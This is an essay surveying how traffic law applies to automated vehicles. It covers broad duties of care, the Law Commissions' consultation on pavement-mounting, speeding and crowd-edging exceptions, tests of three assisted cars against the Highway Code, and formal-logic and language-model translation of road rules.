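A legislature can leave unsaid much of what drivers already know. The House of Lords relied on such knowledge in *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson*, a 1949 case about a pedestrian. Lord Uthwatt rejected the idea that drivers may assume everyone else will take reasonable care. He said they don't have to expect every kind of folly, but they may not ignore "the teachings of experience as to the form those follies commonly take" (quoted in 39 Essex Chambers, *Vulnerable road users*, 2021).

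No statute lists the foolish things people do on the road. Most drivers have been walking, cycling and riding in cars since childhood, so they know that people run for buses without looking. The *Highway Code* reminds them that other people may have poor sight or hearing, and that this may not be obvious.

German law even relies on drivers to negotiate. Under section 11 of the regulations, drivers with priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires it. Other drivers may count on this only once they have reached an understanding with the driver giving way, in practice often by a nod or a wave. The regulations don't define "understanding", and drivers rarely need a definition.

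Broad wording lets a court consider facts that no legislature could have known in advance, such as where a child was standing and how much of the pavement the driver could see. A precise rule can cover only the facts its drafters thought to include.

### The price of broad wording

The most obvious drawback of broad wording is that drivers may not know what the law requires until they have broken it. Hart accepted this as a consequence of using variable standards, and Kaplow thought people were more likely to follow a rule if they could easily work out beforehand how it applied.

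Montana was an extreme case in the 1990s. On many roads it had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, only a requirement to drive at a "reasonable and proper" speed. Police stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the state's Supreme Court struck down the requirement as too vague, because motorists could not tell what speed was illegal and the law left that decision to individual officers, judges and juries. The legislature then set numerical limits.

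Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) took a less strict view in 2022 of a criminal offence aimed at illegal racing. The offence covers driving at an unsuitable speed, "grossly" against traffic rules and recklessly, in order to go as fast as possible. The BVerfG upheld it, partly because earlier judgments had already made the terms "grossly" and "recklessly" precise enough. Court decisions can therefore provide some of the notice that a statute lacks, but they come too late for drivers in the early cases, and few motorists read them.

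Broad wording can also lead to uneven enforcement. The CPS lists reading a map, tuning a radio and adjusting a satnav as examples of both careless and dangerous driving. The charge depends on whether the inattention was momentary or amounted to dangerous distraction, and two prosecutors could easily disagree about how to classify four seconds of inattention. Speed limits leave less room for disagreement because a camera can measure speed.

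Hindsight is harder to guard against. People who know that something went wrong tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. The CPS's instruction to judge the error and ignore its consequences is a sensible response, but many cases come to court only because there was a collision. A driver who makes the same mistake on an empty road will probably never be prosecuted. An unexplained collision can also be evidence of carelessness in itself.

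For human drivers, the case for broad duties still seems stronger. Precise rules already cover many of the most common situations, and drivers share enough experience to agree on most of the rest. Replacing due care entirely with precise rules would require either a rulebook too long for anyone to use or a short one that permitted plainly dangerous driving.

### One decision, repeated by a fleet

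This account fits an automated fleet less well, because its designers decide once how the cars will pass a cyclist, and the software may then repeat that decision millions of times. Kaplow's trade-off seems to favor a precise rule here. After a million uses in the earlier example, the precise rule has cost about 1 million and the open standard about 4 million.

But human drivers already pass cyclists millions of times, and the calculation counts every use of the law, whoever is driving. A fleet instead changes the cost of each use. The figure of 4 applies when somebody has to work out what due care means every time. A company can do that work once, at a cost of perhaps 500, and then apply the answer at a cost of 1 each time, as with a precise rule. A million uses of the open standard would then cost 1,000,510, against 1,000,100 for the precise rule, so almost all of the large saving from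 precision would disappear.

There are better reasons to want more precise rules for fleets. A court that finds a human driver passed a cyclist too closely has judged one manoeuvre, but the same finding about an automated car may mean that every car in the company's fleet has been passing cyclists unlawfully for a year. Not knowing in advance exactly what the law requires is therefore much more expensive for the company than for a single driver. Companies might also interpret due care differently, which would make their cars harder for cyclists to predict. And precise rules no longer have to be simple, because software can easily store a rule that takes account of rain, worn tyres and the time of day.

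None of this helps with situations nobody has thought of. Like the legislators Hart described, a software designer can't foresee all the facts and may not have decided which interests should give way. A mistaken precise rule would also do more damage in a fleet of automated cars, because the cars would keep following it until somebody changed the software. A human driver may realize that a rule makes no sense in an odd situation and depart from it.

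Hart described another technique, which lawmakers use for industries. The legislature sets a broad requirement, such as "safe systems of work", and a specialist body studies the industry and turns the requirement into detailed rules. The legislature can delay penalties until those rules exist, so that businesses aren't punished for guessing wrong about what the requirement means. Hart contrasted this with due care, where individuals strike the balance themselves. A company with thousands of automated cars is more like an industry than an individual driver, because it can give evidence to an inquiry and update all its cars when the rules change. This favours settling much more of the law on common manoeuvres in advance, and keeping a broad duty for everything else.

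## What happens when driver rules are applied to a machine

The simplest proposal for regulating an ADS is to transfer the driver's duties under traffic law to the system, so that nobody has to write a second traffic code. British policy began close to this position. McLachlan and colleagues report that when the government consulted on automated lane keeping, it proposed to test such systems for compliance with the relevant traffic rules.

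Driver rules are hard to apply to a machine because drivers have legal duties beyond driving. In November 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend changes to the law, published the first consultation paper in a joint review of self-driving vehicles. They analysed 69 offences that a driver can commit. Some arise from steering, braking or accelerating, but a driver must also insure the car, keep it roadworthy, report accidents and make sure that children wear seat belts.

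### Five kinds of driver rule

Speed limits and red lights transfer to an ADS more or less unchanged, since a 30 mph limit means the same whoever is driving. Even so, American robotaxis have illegally passed stopped school buses, although the rule against it is quite exact. When a human driver speeds, the police usually have only one person to look for, but several parties could be at fault when an automated car does. The Law Commissions listed six possible reasons: the developer might have written a faulty program, issued a faulty update or deliberately ignored the law; the highway authority might have failed to pass on a new limit; the person responsible for the car might not have installed an update; or somebody might have loaded unauthorised software.

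Other rules become unnecessary when a machine drives. Rule 161 of the Highway Code tells drivers to use their mirrors throughout the journey, because people can't see behind themselves. A car with rear-facing sensors doesn't need mirrors, though it still needs to detect what is behind it. McLachlan and colleagues suggest that an ADS may not need a demisted windscreen either, as long as it can check that nothing is blocking its cameras and radar.

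The ban on drink-driving still matters if a person may have to take over from the software, even though software can't get drunk. The Law Commissions proposed a new legal role for that person, the "user-in-charge", who would not be the driver while the system was on but would have to be qualified, fit to drive and sober. Passengers in a car that never needs a human to take over would not have to be sober.

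A few driver rules would obstruct the use of driverless cars. British regulations forbid anyone to leave a car on a road with its engine running unless a person licensed to drive it is attending it. A robotaxi on its way to the next passenger would apparently break that rule because there is nobody in it.

Other duties still make sense without a driver, but it isn't clear who should carry them out. British law, for example, makes the driver responsible for keeping children under 14 in the right seat belt or restraint for the whole journey. McLachlan and colleagues thought a car could easily warn its passengers and then stop until they buckled up, but the Law Commissions doubted that stopping would be safe if a child undid the belt mid-journey. Tennessee makes parents or guardians responsible when a child travels alone in an automated car. The Law Commissions worried that punishing parents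 for something that happened while they were absent might stretch the criminal law too far.

Duties after a crash raise the same problem. A driver must stop and give identifying details, or else report the accident to the police within 24 hours. An empty car can stop, display its insurance details and perhaps connect people to a telephone helpline. But its sensors may not register a minor impact, such as one that injures a small dog, so the car may not stop.

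Some rules require judgements about other people's interests or expectations. The duty to show reasonable consideration is an obvious example, but even using an indicator can require them. Rule 103 tells drivers to signal clearly and in good time, but not when the signal would mislead. A driver who wants to pull over just beyond a side road should wait until after the side road to signal, or others may expect the car to turn into it. McLachlan and colleagues wrote this rule as a short logical formula, but "misleading" is one of its inputs, so somebody still has to work out what other drivers are likely to think.

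The last group consists of rules with unstated exceptions. Drivers know that they sometimes have to cross a solid centre line to get past an obstruction. The Highway Code lists some of these exceptions, such as passing a stationary vehicle when it is safe, but it can't cover everything. For example, it forbids overtaking a car that has stopped at a pedestrian crossing to let people cross. The Law Commissions thought that this rule didn't necessarily forbid passing a bus that had broken down there. Most drivers would look for pedestrians and go round the bus without thinking about the rule's wording.

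Even speed limits need interpretation before a computer can apply them. In an American experiment that the Law Commissions describe, a person drove at the speed limit for just over an hour while a computer recorded the car's speed. The researchers gave the data to 52 programmers and asked them to write code that counted the speeding offences. The programs counted between 0 and 932. Some programmers were told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent, and they made different choices about tolerances and about when one offence ended and the next began.

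This is partly a problem of enforcement, since a car that stayed slightly below the limit would presumably have kept a clean record under most of the programs. But the experiment also exposed an ambiguity about when a driver must comply with a new limit. The programmers assumed that drivers had ample notice of each change, whereas the researchers thought the law might need to allow time to slow down after the sign. Westhofen and colleagues, who formalised part of German traffic law for the workshop volume edited by Borges and colleagues, use the term "congruence problem" for the difficulty of making a system's interpretation of a rule match the legal one.

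### Three cars around London

McLachlan and colleagues also compared the Highway Code with real cars. They tested a 2018 Vauxhall Insignia, a 2019 Mitsubishi Shogun Sport and a 2020 BMW 740Li over three weeks on roads in Greater London. The paper reports 23 rules, although the ranges it lists add up to 24.

For each rule or group of rules, the team described the requirement in plain English, rewrote it as Boolean logic and drew the logic as a flow diagram, which they call a Lawmap. They then read the manufacturer's documents to identify the relevant equipment and tested it in simulated and real conditions. In the pedestrian tests, they drove at 20 mph towards a padded mannequin that either stood still or crossed in front of the car.

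The results cover 28 requirements. The table below leaves out those for which a car had no relevant equipment.

| Highway Code rules | Subject | Vauxhall met | Mitsubishi met | BMW met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99–100 | Seat belts and child restraints | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 103–105 | Signals and signs | 1 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 9 |
| 113 | Lights | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 127–132 | Lane markings | 3 of 4 | No equipment | 3 of 4 |
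| 137–138 | Keeping left | 0 of 1 | No equipment | 0 of 1 |
| 191–199 | Pedestrian crossings | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 229 | Snow, ice and the planned route | 3 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Total | | 11 of 25 | 6 of 14 | 15 of 28 |

The BMW had the most equipment and still failed 13 of the 28 requirements. Its camera repeatedly read one 30 mph sign as 80 mph. On a four-lane country road, it would change lanes across a double solid centre line. It also stayed out of the left-hand lane until the driver told it to move back. None of the cars recognised traffic lights, so they could not follow even the basic rule of stopping at red.

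The pedestrian results were worse. The BMW never correctly identified a pedestrian, but it braked in the 30% of cases where it displayed the pedestrian as a small stationary vehicle. The Vauxhall warned its driver but rarely braked in time to avoid touching the mannequin. The Mitsubishi stopped, but so early and sharply that the people inside found it uncomfortable.

A total score hides much of this. The BMW failed all three pedestrian requirements but met three others by reporting incidents, showing congestion and suggesting different routes, and the total gives both sets equal weight. The scoring also reflects the researchers' ideas about how a car should comply. All three cars failed a requirement to switch off driver assistance when a passenger unbuckled, although the seat-belt rules don't require this. The paper reports percentages without the number of trials, and its stop-sign results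 are inconsistent. In the text, the BMW recognised fixed stop signs and missed those held up by school crossing patrols, but in the table it failed to identify most stop signs.

The main limitation is that these were assistance systems, which carmakers had designed for a human who would watch the road and correct mistakes. The paper describes the BMW as a Level 3 car, apparently because of a feature that drives in slow traffic jams. But it also reports that the car warned drivers who looked away or took their hands off the wheel for too long, and drivers at Level 3 don't have to keep watching. The car also predates the Mercedes system that Sever and Contissa call the first fully certified Level 3 system. The BMW was almost certainly a Level 2 car, in which case the team didn't test an ADS.

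McLachlan and colleagues concluded that it would be impossible to hold such systems to every current British road rule. That was plainly true of these three cars, but it doesn't follow for an ADS, because most of the failures came from poor detection or missing functions, which engineers can improve. But a better camera won't resolve what counts as a misleading signal or who should check a child's seat belt. The test is more useful for separating these two kinds of problem than for its overall scores.

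### Mounting the pavement

McLachlan and colleagues also suggested that automated cars may need to be capable of "strategic rule breaking", since even the best human drivers don't always follow every rule. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had already asked the public about three cases: mounting the pavement, exceeding the speed limit and edging through a crowd. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses the 178 responses to the whole consultation. The responses came from carmakers, insurers, lawyers, safety groups and private individuals who had chosen to take part, so the percentages don't measure public opinion.

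Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can't stop in time, but the pavement looks empty. An Act of 1835 makes it an offence in England to drive on the footpath beside a road, with no explicit exceptions. (A 1988 offence does have an exception for saving life.) The Law Commissions thought that no prosecutor would charge a human driver for swerving, and that failing to swerve could amount to careless or even dangerous driving. But some developers argued that an automated car that braked and stayed on the road would have followed every rule, and that the developer would not be liable. One person compared the car to a tram, which nobody expects to leave its rails to avoid someone on the track.

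Of the 124 people and organisations that answered, 52% expressly supported allowing an automated car to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, 56% supported it to let an emergency vehicle pass and 37% to keep traffic moving. Supporters mostly argued that the car should have the same options as a human driver. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, said that people already accept a hierarchy of rules, in which avoiding a child matters more than staying off an empty pavement.

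Transport Systems Catapult, a transport research agency, argued that swerving would very rarely be the best response at 30 mph. The car's sensors might miss people coming out of buildings or gardens, and the bump of the kerb might make the car hard to control. A ban on swerving would also reassure people on the pavement that no automated car would swerve at them. Better sensors could weaken the first argument, but pedestrians would still have reason to want a guarantee.

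The two sides were closer on making way for emergency vehicles, because a car can do this slowly. The road safety charity Brake said that sudden swerves onto the pavement should never be allowed, but it accepted slow movements for an ambulance or fire engine if the developer could show they were safe. The bus and coach operators' association suggested a maximum speed of about 5 km/h. *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), by the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart, says that mounting the pavement could be allowed only if a full safety case justified it. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about mounting the pavement at speed.

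### Exceeding the speed limit

British police guidelines generally reserve fixed penalties for drivers who exceed the speed limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Law Commissions asked whether an automated driving system should ever be allowed to use this margin, and the 123 respondents were split roughly evenly.

Motorists were much keener. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 of them, and 85% supported letting automated cars exceed the limit within the margin in the interests of safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision. Support was 75% for avoiding sharp braking when the limit drops and 68% for keeping traffic flowing.

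The support services company Amey described an automated car that is overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when it detects another lorry broken down in the outside lane. Speeding up might get the car past the moving lorry before it reaches the stationary one. Others worried that a few slower cars could be dangerous in faster traffic. The insurer Zurich pointed to the A9 in Scotland, where it said safety improved after the limit for heavy lorries rose from 40 to 50 mph. However, Zurich's example supports changing a bad limit rather than letting software exceed it.

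The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) made the fullest argument for strict compliance. Norbury's *Response to the Law Commissions ‘joint preliminary consultation paper’ on Automated Vehicles* sets out the principle behind its policy, which is that automated vehicles should comply with traffic laws. In its view, the police margin allows for inaccurate measuring equipment and lets officers concentrate on serious offenders, but doesn't give anyone permission to speed. PACTS also rejected examples like Amey's because it thought an ADS should avoid getting into such situations. It accepted small, brief variations, such as those caused by a change in gradient.

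Transport Systems Catapult also objected that if the law allowed a margin above the speed limit, manufacturers would compete to use all of it, and 35 mph would become the new limit. A car at 35 mph carries 36% more kinetic energy than the same car at 30 mph, so collisions would be more severe.

The opponents' argument is stronger. Human drivers need some margin because their attention wanders and their speedometers aren't perfect, but neither reason gives an ADS much excuse for planning to speed. If a lower limit ahead would force the car to brake sharply, the car can usually start slowing down sooner. Amey's emergency is harder to dismiss, but it would justify a narrow exception for avoiding a collision, not a general allowance of 10% plus 2 mph.

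### Edging through a crowd

The third question, which shocked many respondents, was whether an automated car could ever edge through pedestrians at some risk of injuring anyone who didn't move. Around 60 of the 125 who answered were strongly against it, and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with safeguards.

Charles Fox, who uses game theory to study encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles, argued that some threat was unavoidable. A pedestrian who can save ten seconds by stepping in front of a car gains by doing so unless the expected penalty outweighs the time saved. If everyone knows that the car will always stop and that nothing else will happen, the expected penalty is zero, so stepping out is always worthwhile and the car may never get anywhere. In one trial, pedestrians deliberately obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours.

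Opponents pointed out that some people can't move quickly, or may not see or hear the car coming. Others may have good reason to stay where they are, such as a group helping someone who has collapsed in the road. A human driver would normally understand that scene at once. Sustrans, which promotes walking and cycling, saw the idea as another sign of how far transport policy favours cars.

Fox's argument doesn't require a risk of injury. His response to the consultation said that the car must be able to hit people "or otherwise inflict some other negative utility", which could be any unwelcome consequence. Partly to provoke debate, one respondent suggested increasingly loud warnings or a spray of water. Others wanted to use the car's recordings to prosecute people who blocked it on purpose. A small but certain nuisance might deter pranksters as effectively as a tiny chance of a broken leg.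 The engineering consultancy Apollo Vehicle Safety noted that edging forward to encourage people to move is different from being prepared to touch them. A car could edge forward and still stop before making contact.

### Strict compliance or written exceptions

Both sides in the wider dispute appealed to equal treatment. Supporters of exceptions said automated cars should be able to do what sensible human drivers do. PACTS said it would be wrong to let them do what the law forbids humans to do. Both arguments can sound right because human drivers often depend on leniency. Police and prosecutors may overlook a minor breach that prevented something worse. But English judges have been wary of recognising a general defence of necessity, partly because too many defendants might claim to have chosen the lesser evil.

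Leniency is a poor basis for designing software because a developer has to decide in advance whether the whole fleet will break a rule. PACTS found it hard to see how a manufacturer could escape liability for a collision if it had deliberately programmed the car to break the law.

Strict compliance also carries a legal risk. A car that obeys every minor rule may still hit someone whom a careful and competent driver would have avoided. A 2018 resolution by the UN's road safety forum says automated systems should put safety first and try to tolerate other people's mistakes. The Law Commissions took this to mean that following the rules would not necessarily be enough.

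The Metropolitan Police suggested that the car should always obey the law and leave any decision to break it to the user-in-charge. This could work for a car stuck in front of an ambulance, but not when a child runs into the road or the car is empty.

That leaves written exceptions, which are easiest to justify when two duties conflict and hardest when they would only save time. FiveAI, a British developer, had called for a "digital highway code" setting out when software could cross a centre line, mount the pavement or proceed at broken traffic lights. The code would also cover courtesies such as letting others merge. Many respondents wanted regulators and developers to work together on a code of this kind. One objected that regulators could end up serving the industry's interests if companies helped change the rules.

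In 2019 the Law Commissions concluded that no code could set precise rules for every situation. They suggested a forum modelled on a Singaporean working group, in which developers and regulators meet under an independent chair. Singapore's guidance ranks road rules by importance, with safety first and traffic flow second.

In January 2022, the final report recommended a new Automated Vehicles Act, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Summary of Law Commission recommendations* adds that the user-in-charge would be immune from liability for traffic offences while the car drove itself, and that a forum would consider how road rules should develop and advise the government. Under the 2019 plan, the forum would also have explained to the public when an automated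 car might cross a white line or mount the pavement, so pedestrians could have read the exceptions and objected to them before a car used one. Parliament has since defined "legally" specifically for automated driving.

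## Turning traffic law into formal rules and design requirements

A "digital highway code" of the kind FiveAI proposed has to be written in a formal language. A survey in the workshop volume edited by Borges and colleagues compares the main candidates by translating the German rule against crossing a solid white line into each of them. The simplest languages are easy to understand and to run on a computer, but they express little more than a condition and its consequence. Richer languages can also handle exceptions, broken duties and the timing of events, but they are less intuitive and harder to implement.

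### Seat belts as equations

McLachlan and colleagues used Boolean logic, in which every statement is either true or false and the only connecting words are "and", "or" and "not". Their version of Rule 99 of the Highway Code, on seat belts, starts from two statements:

- A: the occupant is an adult, or a child who is over 14 or taller than 1.35 metres.
- C: there is no seat belt fitted or available.

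If A and C are both true, the result is X, meaning that the occupant can't wear a belt. If A is true and C is false, the result is Y, meaning that the occupant must wear one. With × for "and" and ~ for "not", this gives two equations:

X = A × C
Y = A × ~C

The team then drew the rule as a Lawmap and checked that each equation had a matching path through the diagram. A lawyer can check the Lawmap without reading the equations, and a programmer can translate the equations almost directly into code.

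Rule 99 also exempts people with medical exemption certificates and people delivering or collecting goods over less than 50 metres. These two equations have no variable for either exemption, so a passenger with a certificate would apparently have to wear a belt. A programmer could fix this by adding a statement E for "exempt" and changing the second equation to Y = A × ~C × ~E. But every new exception means rewriting the equation, and it soon becomes hard to tell which part came from which sentence of the law.

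The survey identifies two deeper problems with Boolean logic. First, it treats each statement as an indivisible unit, so a formula about crossing a solid line implies nothing about overtaking, although any driver can see that overtaking on a narrow road means crossing the line. Second, it handles broken rules poorly. If one formula states that cars on this road don't cross the line and another records that a car crossed it, the two contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Programmers can avoid this by keeping the law and the facts in separate sets and testing whether they are consistent.

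### Duties and exceptions

Deontic logic avoids the contradiction by adding the concepts "obligatory", "forbidden" and "permitted". An action is usually defined as obligatory if it happens in every possible world where nobody breaks a rule. The real world may not be one of those worlds, so a driver can have a duty to stay behind the line and still cross it.

The definition has the odd result that anyone obliged to deliver a letter is also obliged to deliver it or burn it. A more practical problem is that some duties arise only after a breach. A driver who has carelessly hit a parked car must stop, but that collision wouldn't happen in a world where nobody breaks a rule, so the simplest deontic logics can't represent the duty properly.

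In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Prakken used Dutch traffic law to examine features that traditionally cause trouble for computer models of legal reasoning, including exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms, changes in the law and the need for common sense. Defeasible logic was designed to handle exceptions and conflicts. Its basic unit is the defeasible rule, which holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it.

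In the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues combine defeasible and deontic logic to formalise the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake a vehicle unless the driver has a clear view of any approaching traffic and can safely overtake. In simplified notation, their version is:

```
R1:  (always)                              => FORBIDDEN: overtake
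R2:  clear view AND can safely overtake    => PERMITTED: overtake
R2 overrides R1
```

When both conditions in R2 are true, R1 and R2 conflict, and the last line gives priority to the permission in R2. When either condition is false, only R1 applies and the driver must stay put. If the legislature adds another exception, a programmer can add a new rule and a new priority without changing R1.

Translating law into formal rules can still introduce mistakes. Rule 141 forbids overtaking to the left of a vehicle, but one of its exceptions lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe. The formal version of that exception also requires the driver to pass "in a marked lane", a condition that appears in a different exception. A program that followed the formal version would not pass a stopped car on the left on an unmarked road, even when the law allows it.

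### What "safely" means to a computer

The words in these two rules differ in how much work they leave for somebody to do before a computer can use them.

| Words in the rule | Kind | What settles them |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is stationary (141) | Measurable | Sensors |
| The vehicle is signalling right (141) | Measurable | Sensors |
| The road has several lanes (141) | Measurable | A map or cameras |
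| Overtakes (140, 141) | Needs interpretation | A decision about when overtaking begins and ends |
| Clear view of approaching traffic (140) | Needs interpretation | A decision about how far the driver must be able to see |
| Can safely overtake (140) | Purely evaluative | A judgement about how much risk is acceptable |

"Endanger" in German traffic law is also evaluative, as is "unnecessarily" in the British example of driving unnecessarily slowly. Sensors can supply relevant facts, but facts alone cannot determine how much danger is too much or which delays are necessary.

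Suppose an automated car needs 10 seconds to pass a lorry at 100 km/h, and an oncoming car, also travelling at 100 km/h, is 650 metres away. Together the two cars cover 556 metres in that time, so the overtaking car returns to its lane with 94 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to spare. A developer who defines "safely" as a margin of at least 1 second will permit the manoeuvre, and one who requires 3 seconds will forbid it. Both can use the same R1 and R2, because the logic sets out where "safely" belongs in the rule and what follows from it but leaves its definition to the developer.

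Many-valued logic, in which a statement can be partly true, still requires this decision. An engineer could treat "can safely overtake" as 0.6 true, but would have to choose how that figure depends on the margin and how high it must be before the car pulls out.

The Queensland team's own experiment supports the same conclusion. The team designed 40 overtaking manoeuvres across eight traffic scenarios, with two clear-cut cases and three borderline ones in each, and asked ordinary drivers and experts to judge them. Participants agreed with the system about whether the manoeuvre was legal 84% of the time on average in the clear cases, but only 59% of the time in the borderline ones, which is not much better than chance. The researchers had deliberately placed the borderline cases close to the system's calculated threshold, and they took the low agreement as a sign that these cases really were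 borderline. But they had chosen the threshold themselves, and participants had no particular reason to share it. There was also no official answer to check the judgements against, because only Australian courts can interpret the rules authoritatively.

### Adding time

Many driving rules depend on the order and timing of events. Temporal logic can express these with phrases such as "always", "until" and "throughout the previous 3 seconds". For example, the Highway Code advises drivers to signal in good time. An engineer might choose 3 seconds, a figure that isn't in the Code, and write this rule: whenever the car begins to change lanes, its indicator has been on throughout the previous 3 seconds. A program can check this against a recording. If the indicator came on at 9.6 seconds and the lane change began at 12.0, the car signalled for only 2.4 seconds and broke the engineer's rule.

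Researchers saw early on that recordings could help to settle blame. Bhuiyan and colleagues describe how Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff formalised part of the Vienna Convention to identify which vehicle was liable for a collision, using a black box that recorded the automated car's behaviour. The pair used higher-order logic, a very expressive language, and Rizaldi and others later built monitors based on temporal logic. Rizaldi and Althoff hoped to ensure that automated cars always obeyed the rules and so could never be liable. Bhuiyan and colleagues object that it is nearly always possible to break a rule, and that a formal system has to allow for this.

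Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, summarise how a group led by Maierhofer translated German motorway rules into metric temporal logic, which can include time limits in seconds. The group extracted each rule from the legal text, made it concrete, defined the predicates and then assembled the formula. Most of the legal judgement happens in the second step, before anyone writes any logic.

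Westhofen and colleagues give the best indication of how much of a traffic code this approach can cover. Working with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company, they identified more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms. Of the 111, 62% could be formalised completely. The rest were left incomplete because they relied on terms that could not be fully formalised. There were fewer than 60 such terms out of more than 600, and about half of them were a problem because they were legally vague.

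The team dealt with vague terms by writing two versions of a rule, one to detect definite compliance and another to detect definite violation. For example, German drivers must "generally" keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop if it brakes suddenly. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, such as vehicles in a convoy or traffic that has just started moving. The compliance version exempts only convoys, while the violation version also exempts cars travelling at 36 km/h or less. A car that follows too closely at 20 km/h, and isn't in a convoy, is therefore classed as neither compliant nor in violation. A lawyer then has to review the case, which is less convenient than getting a yes or no but better than giving a precise answer that the law doesn't support.

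The researchers built working checks for only 26 rules and tested them on simulated traffic, so the study shows more about translating the law into formal rules than about checking whether real cars obey it.

### Rules in restricted English

Formulas are a poor way to show the public what an automated car may do. An alternative is Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. Prolog can express any computation, so the restricted wording doesn't limit what a rule can do.

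Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, used it for the Highway Code's rules on junctions, numbers 170 to 183. They argue that people and automated cars should follow a single text that both can use. One of their rules begins "a vehicle potentially violates entering the junction if the vehicle has red light" and adds the condition that the vehicle isn't stopped. Read literally, this would also apply to a car still braking for the light, unless the system checks only cars that have reached the junction.

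The system separates detecting a possible breach from judging it. In a simulation with three roads and two junctions, software monitors act like traffic cameras and log cars that seem to break a rule. A separate program then judges each case based on the vehicle's type and goal. It classes running a red light as a mitigated violation for an ambulance but a punishable one for an ordinary car.

The simulation assumes that the vehicles' sensors are always right. Under Rule 171 of the Highway Code, drivers at a stop sign should wait for a "safe gap in the traffic", and deciding whether a gap is safe takes just as much judgment when the rule is written in Logical English.

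### Language models as translators

With all these methods, experts have to translate the law by hand and revise the translation whenever the law changes. Researchers are now trying to automate this work with large language models. One system, TR2MTL, translates German and Vienna Convention rules into metric temporal logic. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that its accuracy was 72.91% with GPT-4 and a prompt that made the model reason step by step.

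Zin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a harder set of 20 rules, which they drew from German court decisions about the solid white line. They compared three ways of producing Prolog:

| Input and method | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legal wording, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 | 8 |
| A version in near-Logical English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 | 9 |
| Ordinary legal wording, with a four-stage prompt and no examples | 15 of 20 | 5 |

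The prompt had four stages, in which the model had to identify who may or may not do what, describe the scene in plain words, turn the description into logic, and present the result with an explanation. For a rule against using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid line, the model described two adjacent lanes with traffic in opposite directions and a slower vehicle ahead. The rule doesn't mention most of these details, but the model included them in the Prolog conditions, which therefore contain background knowledge that a plain Boolean formula lacks.

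It also causes errors. For example, the model inferred that a solid white line separates opposing traffic, but such a line can also divide lanes going the same way. The mistake did no harm here because the finished rule separately required an oncoming lane, but it might do harm in another rule.

With only 20 rules, each one counts for five percentage points, so the first two methods differ by a single rule. The results for the four-stage prompt are more encouraging. GPT-4.1 was already an old model when the paper appeared in September 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But even if only one rule in 20 were wrong, a lawyer would need to review the rules before anyone installed them in a fleet.

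Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, worked on the earlier step of finding the provisions that apply to a situation. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the road features, weather and traffic it concerned, using 227 categories. They then tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-8B, could reproduce the labels.

Without special training, the model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it assigned were correct. For example, it tended to label any provision mentioning traffic lights as being about junctions. After the researchers trained a short set of cues for each category, the model still found 95% of the correct labels, and 76% of the labels it assigned were correct.

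The team also used the method to derive driving requirements for 896 combinations of road and traffic features, and reported gains of 36.9% for things a car must do and 38.2% for things it must not do. They scored these requirements by how closely their text matched human-written ones. This scoring can miss serious errors. For example, "Slow to 50 km/h before the crossing" shares six of its seven words with "Slow to 30 km/h before the crossing", so it scores 86% on a simple measure of word overlap.

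### From a zebra crossing to the brakes

An engineer can have a correct formula and still not know why a car should behave in a certain way. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) criticises translating law directly into formulas because this hides the translator's assumptions. The paper proposes recording those assumptions in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. Part of the ontology describes the road scene, and another part links the car's behaviour to the legal source that requires it.

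Their example is section 26 of the German road traffic regulations. Drivers must let pedestrians cross at a zebra crossing if the pedestrians foreseeably intend to use it, and must approach at a moderate speed. The researchers analysed the section as German lawyers analyse a case. They asked what duties the driver had, set out the legal conditions, compared these with the scene and stated the result. They used an administrative guideline to determine which road marking and sign identify a crossing. Neither text contained criteria for recognising a "foreseeable" intention, so they assumed that a person standing near the crossing intended to cross.

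They then wrote four linked rules:

1. If the crossing's road marking is in the zone ahead, the car has detected the marking.
2. If the car has detected both the marking and the sign, and is near them, there is a valid crossing.
3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car must keep its lane and stop.

The rules worked when the pedestrian stood right beside the crossing. In a second scene, the pedestrian stepped into the road a little before the crossing, between it and the car. Under the legal analysis, this pedestrian also counted as "near" the crossing, but the software divided the road into zones and applied "near" only to the zone next to the crossing. Although the four rules were logically consistent throughout, the software let the car continue at its desired speed, and the car hit the pedestrian.

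Because the assumption about position was documented, the researchers could find it and change it. They removed the requirement about exact location, partly because German courts have sometimes allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings. Now the car stops for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people only chatting. The next version would need further clues, such as posture.

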